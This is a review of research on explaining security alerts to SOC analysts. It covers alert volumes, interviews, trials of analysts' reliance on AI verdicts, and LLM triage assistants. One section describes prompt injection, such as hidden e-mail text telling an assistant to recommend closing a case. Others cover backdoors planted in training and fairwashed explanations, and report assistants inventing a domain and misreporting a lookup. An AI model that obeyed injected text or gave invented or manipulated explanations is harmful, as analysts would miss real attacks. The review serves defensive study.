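*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a real intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker found a way into a database server through an account that had no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. Neither step raised an alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. By 07:11 the server had raised 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for attempts to log in to other systems over the web.

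At 07:11 an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off. About an hour later, outside services confirmed that one of the files was malicious. During the day the team extracted the attacker's addresses from the logs, and in the evening it blocked outside access to the database service on some servers. It took until 23 December to obtain a copy of the server for forensic work.

Past data made the case much clearer than any single alert did. An average machine at the centre raised 0.14 alerts in a four-hour period, so 1,100 was extraordinary. The attacker's address had also scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert. These alerts came from rules, but a learned detector would probably have reacted to the same behaviour. It might have explained the first alert by the number of machines contacted, which would have been correct but would have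 left out the missing password and the downloaded files.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres and found a similar process at all of them. Analysts search the logs to find out whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the machine. Most centres have playbooks that list the steps for each kind of alarm. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks rely on playbooks heavily, since each client has its own requirements. These companies may also have no authority to disconnect anything, so their analysts can only notify the client. One engineer said that analysts in this position tend to pass on doubtful alarms to be safe.

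The reasons analysts record for their decisions may be less reliable than the decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) examined this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*. According to an online summary, analysts often identified real threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. If that is typical, a tool that retrieves similar past cases should show the original logs along with the earlier analyst's note.

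### How many alerts, and how many are false

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one interviewee's estimate of the share of false positives at one centre, and they did not measure it. They also surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent said one in every 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

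Some of this disagreement comes from the term "false positive". The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, a rule may find an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers. A better detector would not necessarily remove these, because recognising them as benign requires information about the organisation.

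Yang and colleagues provide actual counts. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 135,000 until August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020, after the centre had improved its rules and begun to block some sources automatically. For the later period, they sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
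|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Almost all of the 0.01% comes from the database break-in, which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without it, successful attacks would have caused about one alert in a million. In one of the other two attacks in this period, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

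Automatic blocking handled 44.9% of the alerts, which left nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 287 full-time analysts, so the team cannot have examined most of them individually. Explanations also cannot help with attacks that raise no alert, and the centre's network alerts failed to reveal four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners or other parties and tools discovered those four.

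These figures come from an unusually open research network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so other centres may see a different mix of alerts. Newer measurements are scarce. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, but only a small subset had evidence from real operations, and the review still relied on Yang and colleagues for the share of alerts that come from real attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that detection rules create significantly more work for analysts when they do not distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. An explanation that told analysts whether the attack had succeeded would address this problem directly, unlike a list of how much each feature contributed to the alert.

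### What practitioners said they wanted

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. They described four kinds of explanation, using a suspicious file as an example:

- highlighted features, such as the file's contact with a server that attackers are known to use
- similar items, such as three known malicious files that resemble it
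- the model's confidence, such as 90%
- the item's history, such as earlier attacks in which the file appeared.

Ten participants wanted explanations in order to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them in order to understand the security event. The table shows how many participants mentioned each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Had met it in a tool | Thought it would help | To check the model | To understand the event |
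|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 3 | 15 | 7 | 5, together with history |
| Similar items | 3 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence | 7 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| History | 4 | 16 | 2 | 5, together with features |

These numbers mostly measure expectations, because few participants had used such explanations. Only two of the 18 were security analysts by job title, while seven were managers, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to the whole profession. The high approval is less informative than the difference between prioritizing alerts and understanding attacks. A confidence figure can help an analyst decide which alerts to check first, but no participant thought it would help them understand an attack.

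Participants also disagreed about how to use confidence scores. One manager suggested a policy of investigating by hand whenever confidence was below 70%. A researcher said that 72% confidence makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer. A very high score can cause distrust too. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts work with a malware detector that always reported 100% confidence, and one analyst asked why anyone should trust the score. A second tool scored how unusual network traffic was, and some analysts did not understand the difference between unusual and malicious traffic.

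Another manager in Mink and colleagues' study did not know anyone who reacts to an alert without investigating it first. This applies to alerts that reach a person, since the supercomputing centre blocks many sources automatically. An explanation of such an alert is useful if it makes the investigation shorter or better, so Mink and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations save analysts time over the whole task.

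One engineer feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. This error is especially dangerous because it ends the investigation, whereas an analyst who wrongly believes an alert may discover the mistake while checking the logs. An analyst in the study proposed warning users that the machine can be wrong and showing them any inconsistencies in its evidence. Showing the inconsistencies seems more useful, since people will probably stop reading a warning that appears on every alert.

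Participants generally found a rule's output easier to understand than a model's, but one manager described analysts searching for the person who had written a rule to ask what it meant. So even a readable rule can become almost as opaque as a complex model once there are many rules and the people who wrote them have left.

Few participants considered whether an attacker could fool the tool. Only four cited resistance to attack as a reason for choosing one, while ten cited accuracy and ten cited ease of use. Participants generally believed that evading a learned detector takes more skill than evading a rule, which may be why they worried less about it. Buyers who don't ask about attacks on the detector are unlikely to ask whether its explanations can be manipulated.

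### Different explanations for different tiers

Rastogi and colleagues interviewed nine Tier 1, 11 Tier 2 and four Tier 3 analysts. Tier 1 analysts preferred a short summary, recognisable warning signs such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended action. Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that connected alerts across systems and stages of an attack. Tier 3 analysts wanted to see the model's internal workings and its uncertainty, though this finding is the least certain because it comes from only four people. Several analysts with at least three years in the job had less use for basic descriptions of attacks and step-by-step advice.

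Few participants mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions during triage. One Tier 2 analyst would look at the key findings and immediate actions before any feature scores. Others found feature scores useful later, when they investigated an incident in depth or had to explain a risk to someone else.

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants would accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but they present little support for this. Their clearest example is an analyst who said that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it.

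This preference is understandable, since a relevant lead is quick to check and an analyst can drop it if it is wrong. It is also risky, because an explanation can seem relevant without being correct. Suppose four of the explanations for ten real attacks are wrong and make the attacks look harmless. An analyst who trusts them will close the alerts for those four attacks, and the time saved on the other six will not make up for that. Experience may not teach the analyst when to be careful, because months may pass before anyone discovers that a closed alert was real.

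Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a design that would adapt explanations to the analyst and the situation. It would start with a short summary and add detail according to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the investigation. It would also learn from which panels each analyst opens. They mention a pilot in a simulated operations centre, where analysts triaged ten alerts using two interfaces. The average time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 with CORTEX's, but they do not report how many analysts took part, so there is not much evidence for the design yet.

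CORTEX assumes that trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. The 20 ratings that Rastogi and colleagues print do not show this fall. Average trust rises from 4.8 out of 10 for simple explanations to 6.5 for medium ones and 8.3 for the most complex. They left out other ratings for lack of space, so these numbers do not refute the idea. CORTEX would also give the shortest explanations for the most urgent alerts, when a mistake does the most harm. An analyst who sees only "isolate this device" cannot tell if the reason for it is weak, so the supporting evidence should be one click away for every tier.

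### What a list of feature shares leaves out

**Who is affected.** An attribution explains a score, which may be for a connection or a web page. It does not show which employees entered a password or which machines an attacker reached, and sometimes the alert does not either. To reduce the number of alerts, the monitoring tool in Yang and colleagues' study combined many scans from the same source into one alert without listing the targets. The researchers could identify a target machine in only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. Matching the alerts with connection logs raised the number of known targets from 18,115 to 69,356, but the centre deletes those logs after two years.

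Analysts have asked for such links for years. Bridges, Iannacone and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 practitioners for *How do information security workers use host data*. Several wanted tools to join related data, for example by showing which program on a machine was using a particular network port. At the time, they had to make these connections themselves.

Analysts need to know what happened before an alert because an attack usually produces several events, but most attributions explain one row of data at a time. A few failed logins are common, and so is a large file transfer. If a successful login from an unfamiliar address comes between them, the sequence looks much more like a stolen password. One of Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees described having to work out whether several serious alerts belonged to the same attack, which explanations in current tools rarely show.

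Analysts also need to know about the client's business. Alahmadi and colleagues report that one team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a client to another company before learning that the client had just bought that company. Another client sold "drop tables", which an analyst took to be folding tables, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. An explanation that highlighted those two words would have correctly shown why the rule fired, but it would not have helped someone who did not know what the client sold. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

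Similar past cases can supply some of this context if the tool selects them well. A developer in Mink and colleagues' study found that examples from all customers confused people and that cases from the analyst's own environment worked better. A manager wanted only cases from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers in the same campaign tend to behave alike. An engineer also wanted to see how colleagues had prioritised similar alerts, which would save time but could lead the whole team to repeat one early mistake.

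The feature that contributed most to an alert doesn't necessarily show the analyst what to do next. In the database break-in, blocking the port that the server was scanning would have stopped that scan but left the attacker in control of the server. The useful actions were to disconnect the server and close the attacker's access route, and an analyst could not infer either from the number of machines the server had contacted. A manager in Mink and colleagues' study wanted tools to name the addresses and ports to block, but warned that specific instructions are riskier than general explanations because a wrong instruction can make things worse. Another manager said that recommendations might repeat or contradict the organisation's playbook. A tool could avoid this by linking to the relevant playbook step and leaving the choice to the analyst.

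### Evidence for taking down a website

A company can block a website for its own staff without asking anyone. To take the site offline for everybody, it has to convince the site's hosting provider or the registrar that registered its domain, and the site's owner is their customer. Neither can see the detector or its data, so they cannot check a statement that the domain's age added 0.35 to a score.

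The analyst therefore has to turn the explanation into evidence that an outsider can verify:

| Feature in the explanation | Evidence for the host or registrar |
|---|---|
| Title does not match address | dated screenshot of the page with the bank's name and logo, and the bank's real address |
| Password field | the page's code, showing where it sends the password |
| Young domain | the registration record, as supporting evidence only |
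| No phone number | failed attempts to contact the shop, or complaints from customers who paid and received nothing |

Some phishing pages show their real content only to visitors from a certain country or on a phone. The report to the hosting provider should explain how the analyst reached the page. Otherwise the provider may open it, see something harmless and close the case.

Fraud by an online shop is harder to prove than phishing. A copied bank login page is strong evidence in itself, but a fraudulent shop can look the same as an honest new one, and a host that acted on domain age alone would remove both. The rules are also clearer for phishing. Since April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has required registrars of domains such as .com and .store to act when they have actionable evidence of phishing, malware and a few related abuses. Its definition of abuse does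 not specifically mention fraudulent shops. For the shoe shop, the most persuasive evidence would probably be customers' payment records and complaints, but a detector that reads only the website and its registration record does not have them.

Domain age can still help the analyst decide whom to contact. A phishing page on a ten-year-old domain suggests that an attacker broke into a legitimate site or that one of its users uploaded the page. The host or the site's owner can then remove that page and leave the rest online. If the domain is a week old and contains nothing else, suspending all of it is unlikely to harm anyone innocent. A registrar cannot remove a single page, so a report to one is in effect a request to disable the whole domain. A complaint about one page took all of itch.io offline this way. A takedown report should therefore give the page's exact address, name the action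 requested and state what else is on the domain.

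## Presenting explanations: what experiments with analysts have found

Practitioners' stated preferences are weak evidence of which explanations help them, because few of those interviewed had used any. Experiments can measure decisions directly. Participants triage alerts for which the researchers know the correct answers, and the researchers vary what the screen shows. Most such experiments on security tasks cannot distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to agree with the system.

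### Four ways to show a reason

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four displays in a mock dashboard. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each sorted 16 alerts, four per display, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. The order of the displays varied between participants so that practice would not favour any one display.

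One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave the AI's reasons in two or three sentences written by a GPT model. A third gave a counterfactual, such as that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The last showed the bar, with the text one click away.

| | Confidence bars | Short text | Counterfactual | Bars with optional text |
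|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (s) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Self-reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Each column covers 96 decisions. The two best displays, the counterfactual and bars with optional text, differ by only about four decisions, which is not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than bars alone or text alone. The counterfactual was the slowest and most tiring of the four displays, so bars with optional text look like the better choice if further studies confirm these results.

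Nobody worked without an explanation or without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the displays helped. Each person judged only four alerts per display, so a single decision changed their accuracy on that display by 25 percentage points. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, a display could have raised accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with them. The number of changed decisions doesn't settle this, because it includes changes from right to wrong.

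Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. Calibrated trust means trusting a system more when it is right than when it is wrong, which a single average cannot show. Rajhans notes that novices sometimes accepted the text uncritically, which is a reason to doubt that more trust is better.

### Showing fewer features

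*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which groups of features, such as packet counts or header information, an analyst should look at. It learned this from simulated analysts, programs trained to classify network connections and to request only the information they needed.

Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, then classified alerts both with all the features and with only those that ContextBuddy selected. The screen showed SHAP evidence for and against each type of traffic, but no recommended verdict. With only the selected features, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Explanations apparently appeared in both conditions, so the experiment tested the effect of removing features, not of adding an explanation.

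The gain also came mostly from one kind of alert, a false positive on which the model had low confidence. Participants made 52 decisions in each condition and got 34 right with all the features and 45 with the selection. None of the 13 participants classified the low-confidence false positive correctly with all the features, but seven did with the selection, which accounts for seven of the 11 additional correct answers. Each person saw only one such alert per condition, so a peculiarity of those few alerts could explain most of the result.

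In a third condition, participants could bring the hidden features back. Accuracy returned to 65.4% and the time rose to 183 seconds. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, but the result fits the idea that extra features distract people who do not know which ones matter. Participants were much more accurate with the selected features than with all of them, but on average they trusted the explanations slightly less.

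### Better judgement or more agreement

People can misuse a machine's advice in two ways. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the machine's wrong verdicts that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right verdicts that they reject. For yes-or-no decisions, these two shares and the machine's own accuracy determine how often people are right:

accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o),

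where a is the machine's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance.

Suppose a detector is right about 80% of alerts, and analysts reject 20% of its right verdicts and accept 50% of its wrong ones. The analysts are then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. Now suppose a persuasive explanation leads them to reject only 5% of right verdicts but accept 80% of wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 80%, although they catch only 20% of the detector's errors instead of 50%. If new attacks later reduce the detector's accuracy to 60%, analysts with the explanation will be right 65% of the time, and analysts without it 68%.

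An experiment therefore has to do several things to show that explanations improve judgement:

- One group works without the machine, which shows what people can do alone.
- Another group sees the verdict or score but no explanation, which isolates the effect of the explanation.
- The machine makes enough mistakes, with explanations as plausible as those for its correct verdicts. If it is right 95% of the time, 16 alerts will contain fewer than one mistake on average.
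- The researchers report results separately for right and wrong verdicts.

The choice of test items can also affect a study's results. In a user study for *PiMRef* (2025), a detector of phishing e-mails, all five phishing messages were invitations to conferences or journals, and all five harmless ones were account-security notices. A participant who noticed this could have classified every message by its topic. Participants rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, but such ratings are opinions and do not measure decisions.

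Relying on a detection tool is not necessarily bad. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 study of tools that detect phishing websites, which found that people who relied on the tools more were better at avoiding those sites.

### When the machine was wrong

The largest experiment comes close to this design. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a product made by his employer, Microsoft. The agent reads e-mails that employees have reported, gives a verdict and writes a short justification. Each of 167 security analysts triaged 25 real e-mails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 could see its verdicts and justifications and knew roughly how accurate it was. The other 59 did not know about the agent but received the e-mails in the order it had set, with suspected attacks first.

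The agent had classified all the test e-mails correctly, so Bono introduced errors by giving one malicious e-mail in every queue a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless e-mail a "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often the analysts' decisions matched the agent's verdict. The control group did not see the verdicts, so its column shows how often people reach the same answer unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
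|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent's verdict was "harmless", analysts were much more likely to close an e-mail, whether or not that was right. The verdict "malicious" made no significant difference. Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the malicious e-mails that it had wrongly cleared. The control group missed 17% of such e-mails, so seeing the output raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points.

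The experiment cannot show whether the verdict or the justification misled the analysts, because the verdict was on the main screen and the justification was in a separate file that some of them may not have opened.

Bono also reports that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute when they reviewed only those the agent had flagged. By his estimate, 83% of this gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and justifications. The F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, but the agent alone would have scored 1.0 on these e-mails. With a simulated agent that had 80% precision and recall, analysts and agent together reached 0.77, again slightly below the agent's own 0.80. The improvement in accuracy therefore came mainly from the agent and does not show that the analysts' own judgement improved.

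In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues let 58 non-experts question a language model about e-mails or network data. The participants' F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 on phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 on intrusions, in both cases above the model's own score. However, each person judged only six e-mails or four network samples. Everyone in the intrusion task also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain on intrusions.

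That study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date, but the participants' reactions to them are still informative. Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases, gave up a right answer after bad advice in eight, and ignored good advice in 14. In the phishing task, they were much more likely to follow advice phrased with certainty, even when it was wrong. Tariq and colleagues estimate that such phrasing multiplied the odds of following the advice by almost five (an effect of 1.57 in log-odds).

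Some studies found no benefit from explanations. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues of an explanation tool in real use. Analysts rarely opened the tool, and it did not improve their accuracy. Outside security, *From Text to Trust* found that adding a language model's analysis to an AI's predictions of income or reoffending did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

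### Calibrated scores and the cost of mistakes

An explanation gives reasons for a score, but the analyst also needs to know how often alerts with that score are real. A score is calibrated if it matches this frequency, so that 90 of every 100 alerts scored 0.90 are real. Developers can calibrate scores by using alerts with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each score into the probability that the alert is real. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls.

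A calibrated probability can be weighed against the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a needless investigation. Escalation is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is far below the usual 0.5.

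Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested a lower threshold for escalating alerts on the UNSW-NB15 intrusion data. With a random forest, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. With logistic regression, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. A fixed rule made every decision, so these figures show the effect of the lower threshold, not how analysts would respond to a calibrated score. The paper includes a plan for a study with 40 people. It also proposes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but this rule never changes a decision because the threshold of 0.09 already escalates those alerts.

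The cost ratio is hard to choose. If an investigation takes £10 of an analyst's time, a ratio of ten to one implies that a missed attack costs £100, but Capita's fine alone was £14 million. With that figure, the threshold would fall below one in a million, and the team would have to investigate almost everything. The formula also leaves out the delay that each needless investigation causes to other alerts. A team with limited hours can instead rank alerts by probability of attack times likely damage and work down the list as far as it can.

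Calibration helps most when an explanation seems stronger than the evidence. In the earlier example, if analysts see the corrected 49% instead of 0.93 beside a list of suspicious features, they have a reason to look for harmless causes as well.

### Explanations written by language models

A program turns a computed explanation into prose by giving a language model the alert, the score and each feature's share of that score, often with log entries or similar past cases. The prompt also specifies how to structure the text. Rajhans, for example, asked for an observation, then the reasoning, then a conclusion.

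For the page at bank-login-4471.example, suppose the mismatched title contributed +0.38 to the score, the password field +0.27 and the use of HTTPS −0.04. An accurate summary would be that the first two features account for most of the score and HTTPS lowered it slightly. A language model might leave out HTTPS because it does not fit the rest of the explanation, or add that the domain was used in earlier attacks when there is no record of this.

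The explanation might also cite a true fact that the detector did not use. For example, it might cite an e-mail's urgent tone when the detector analysed only the web page. An analyst who checks the e-mail will find that the tone is urgent, so the explanation will seem confirmed even though it misdescribes the detector.

Software can catch some of these errors. *CyberCane* (2026), a system for detecting phishing e-mails, includes a program that compares the claims in an explanation with the recorded evidence. In a test, the program rejected all 30 plausible but wrong explanations, some of which quoted words that were not in the e-mail, and accepted all nine correct ones. An older checker that looked only for keywords had accepted all five explanations with invented similarity values. A human annotator marked 28.8% of 260 sentences as contradicted by the evidence, but a later check found that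 this figure was largely due to the annotator's mistakes.

Checking an explanation against the evidence cannot catch a reason that is true but that the detector did not use. To rule out such reasons, the program has to compare the text with the feature shares as well, or choose the reasons itself and leave only the wording to the language model.

When the language model gives the verdict itself, as many newer assistants do, there may be no feature shares to compare with its explanation. The analyst can check the facts in the text, but not whether they led to the verdict. A general justification may also fit both a genuine message and a phishing one, and then it cannot help the analyst tell them apart. In one of his planted errors, Bono attached the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message to a phishing e-mail that imitated Microsoft 365, and nothing in the justification obviously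 conflicted with the e-mail.

Hahn and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Analysts who worked with the model produced more readable and consistent summaries with less effort.

### How an attacker's words reach the assistant

A detector that uses tabular data receives a domain's age as a number. A language model may also read text that an attacker can write, such as an e-mail, a page title, a file name or a log entry. For instance, a web server's log records the browser name that each visitor's software sends, and that name can be any text.

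The model receives this material together with its instructions and may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could write in a phishing e-mail, in white text on a white background, that the security team sent the message as an exercise and that the report should recommend closing the case. The assistant would read this text even though the employee would not see it. If the assistant followed it, the analyst would get a fluent explanation partly written by the attacker.

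Many of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) raised prompt injection and poisoned data as risks, although the list of risks they were given did not include attacks on the model. In their survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing such assistants for resistance to prompt injection and for how often they invent facts.

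### Assistants in daily use

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and habit more than the technology. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has worked well so far, then skip it again, until the model makes decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they did not always check the output.

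The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations would help. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify a verdict. One engineer objected that a model can give sound reasoning even when it is wrong, which matches the results for the planted errors in Bono's experiment. Some thought that only experts could reliably spot mistakes, while others thought the tools were most useful for junior staff. These are perceptions, and the interviews did not measure how often anyone relied on a wrong answer.

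*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) records what analysts did with an assistant's output. During a fourteen-month study, two of the researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts in a university's security operations centre and built an assistant for the centre. The assistant reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It chooses each lookup based on the result of the previous one. It can only read data, and an analyst closes the ticket.

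Other analysts used the tool in the last four months. In 108 tickets from six analysts, they kept all or part of the draft text in 91% but agreed with the tool's verdict in only 67%. They kept its recommended action in 69% of the tickets, and in the other 34 they deleted it and filed the report without one.

Many disagreements arose because the assistant lacked local knowledge. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using it is suspicious in many companies but ordinary among students.

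The assistant became popular only after it began to attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Analysts had been reluctant to accept the same results when they were given as text, because the model could have invented them. They used the assistant on almost no tickets in the first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four. A new report layout and analysts' growing familiarity with the tool may also have contributed to the increase.

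A screenshot proves what a lookup returned, but not that the lookup was relevant. In one ticket, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background information. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the machine. A screenshot of that lookup would not have been evidence of an infection. In another ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious domain name, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from.

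Banstola and colleagues take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed alert. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of errors that analysts missed is unknown. The analysts were also experienced and chose which tickets to give to the assistant. In 26 tickets, they deleted its statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but a colleague who later looks up the case will not see that there was any doubt.

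The evidence that the assistant saved time is weak. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved the three main users 30% to 50%, but they rely on the analysts' estimates of how long the work takes without it. One of these analysts estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one without the assistant, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with it. The median includes interruptions, so it does not show that the assistant slowed the work.

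### What is left for the analyst to check

Some assistants already make the decision. As of October 2025, Microsoft's phishing agent closed the e-mails it classified as harmless, so analysts did not spend time on them. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that a language model there handles alerts about one account logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. Most of the other interviewees preferred a tool that assists to one that decides.

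Bono argues that his results support automatic closing, because analysts who see a "harmless" verdict tend to agree with it anyway. His own figures suggest a more cautious conclusion. Suppose employees report 1,000 e-mails, of which 118 are malicious, about the share in his sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, would flag 118 e-mails and clear 882, including 24 malicious ones. The rates from the experiment then give these results for the 882:

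| Who reviews the cleared e-mails | Malicious e-mails missed | Harmless e-mails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 11 | 120 |
| Analysts who do not see it | 4 | 300 |

Analysts who had seen the wrong verdict would still catch more than half of the attacks the agent missed. Those who had not seen it would catch more, but would also raise many more false alarms. The real benefit of review is probably smaller, because the planted errors were e-mails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and e-mails that do fool it may also be harder for people to judge.

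Reviewing every e-mail the agent clears would cancel most of the time saved. A team can instead have analysts judge a random sample of these e-mails before they see the agent's verdict. A sample of 100 would contain two or three malicious e-mails on average. Catching them would protect few employees, but with repeated samples the team could tell whether the agent's miss rate was rising, which it cannot learn from flagged e-mails alone.

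For the alerts that still reach them, analysts can check whether each important claim has a source, whether that source concerns the machine or message in the alert, and whether the organisation has a harmless reason for the activity. They should also decide how to respond separately from the verdict, as the university's analysts did when they kept the assistant's evidence and deleted its recommendation.

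## Tampering by someone who controls the model or the reference data

Most of the wrong explanations described so far were accidental, but someone who controls the detector, its training or the background data can make an explanation wrong on purpose, often without changing any verdict an analyst sees. Even an analyst who checks the explanation against the logs assumes that whoever supplied it was trying to describe the detector correctly.

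### Who is in a position to do it

Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), sorts such attacks by what the attacker can change: a single item, the training data, the model, or the whole system that produces scores and explanations. The people in this table can change more than the owner of a flagged website, who can change only the site and poses a separate problem.

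| Role | What they control | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the detector | training, the model and usually the explanation software | any of the attacks below |
| Insider at the organisation | the installed model, the background data, the settings | replace the model or select the background rows |
| Intruder in the training pipeline | training data, training code or the finished model file | plant a hidden reaction to a marker |
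| Auditor or other provider of explanations | the explanation method and its inputs | select the background rows or put a program between the detector and the reader |

The supplier is in the strongest position to tamper, because a customer who buys detection as a service may see only scores and explanations, never the model. Noppel also considers an attacker who publishes a manipulated model online, and one who breaks in and replaces the model in use with a manipulated one.

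Mia and Pritom assume that a developer has full access to the model and that an auditor has partial access or none. Yet their overview of attacks lists the auditor as a possible attacker for an attack that requires retraining the model, which an auditor could not normally do.

An attacker who can alter only the training data seems much weaker than one who can access the training code. Noppel describes a master's thesis that tried to plant a hidden reaction by altering the data. The attack worked in some settings, but it required altering every batch of training data, and a different graphics card or batch order prevented it. Few researchers have tried such attacks, so other ways of altering the data may work better.

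### What it means to hide a feature

Researchers developed many of these attacks to show how a company could conceal that its model discriminates, for example by race or sex. They called this fairwashing, and the term now covers hiding any feature a model relies on. Mia and Pritom define fairwashing as making the explanation give the hidden feature an importance close to zero while keeping the importance of every other feature about the same.

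SHAP cannot meet both conditions if the score and the background average stay the same, because the shares must still add up to the difference between them. If an attacker lowers the young domain's share by 0.40, the shares of the other features must rise by a total of 0.40, so the analyst sees false reasons in place of a true one.

### A wrapper around the detector

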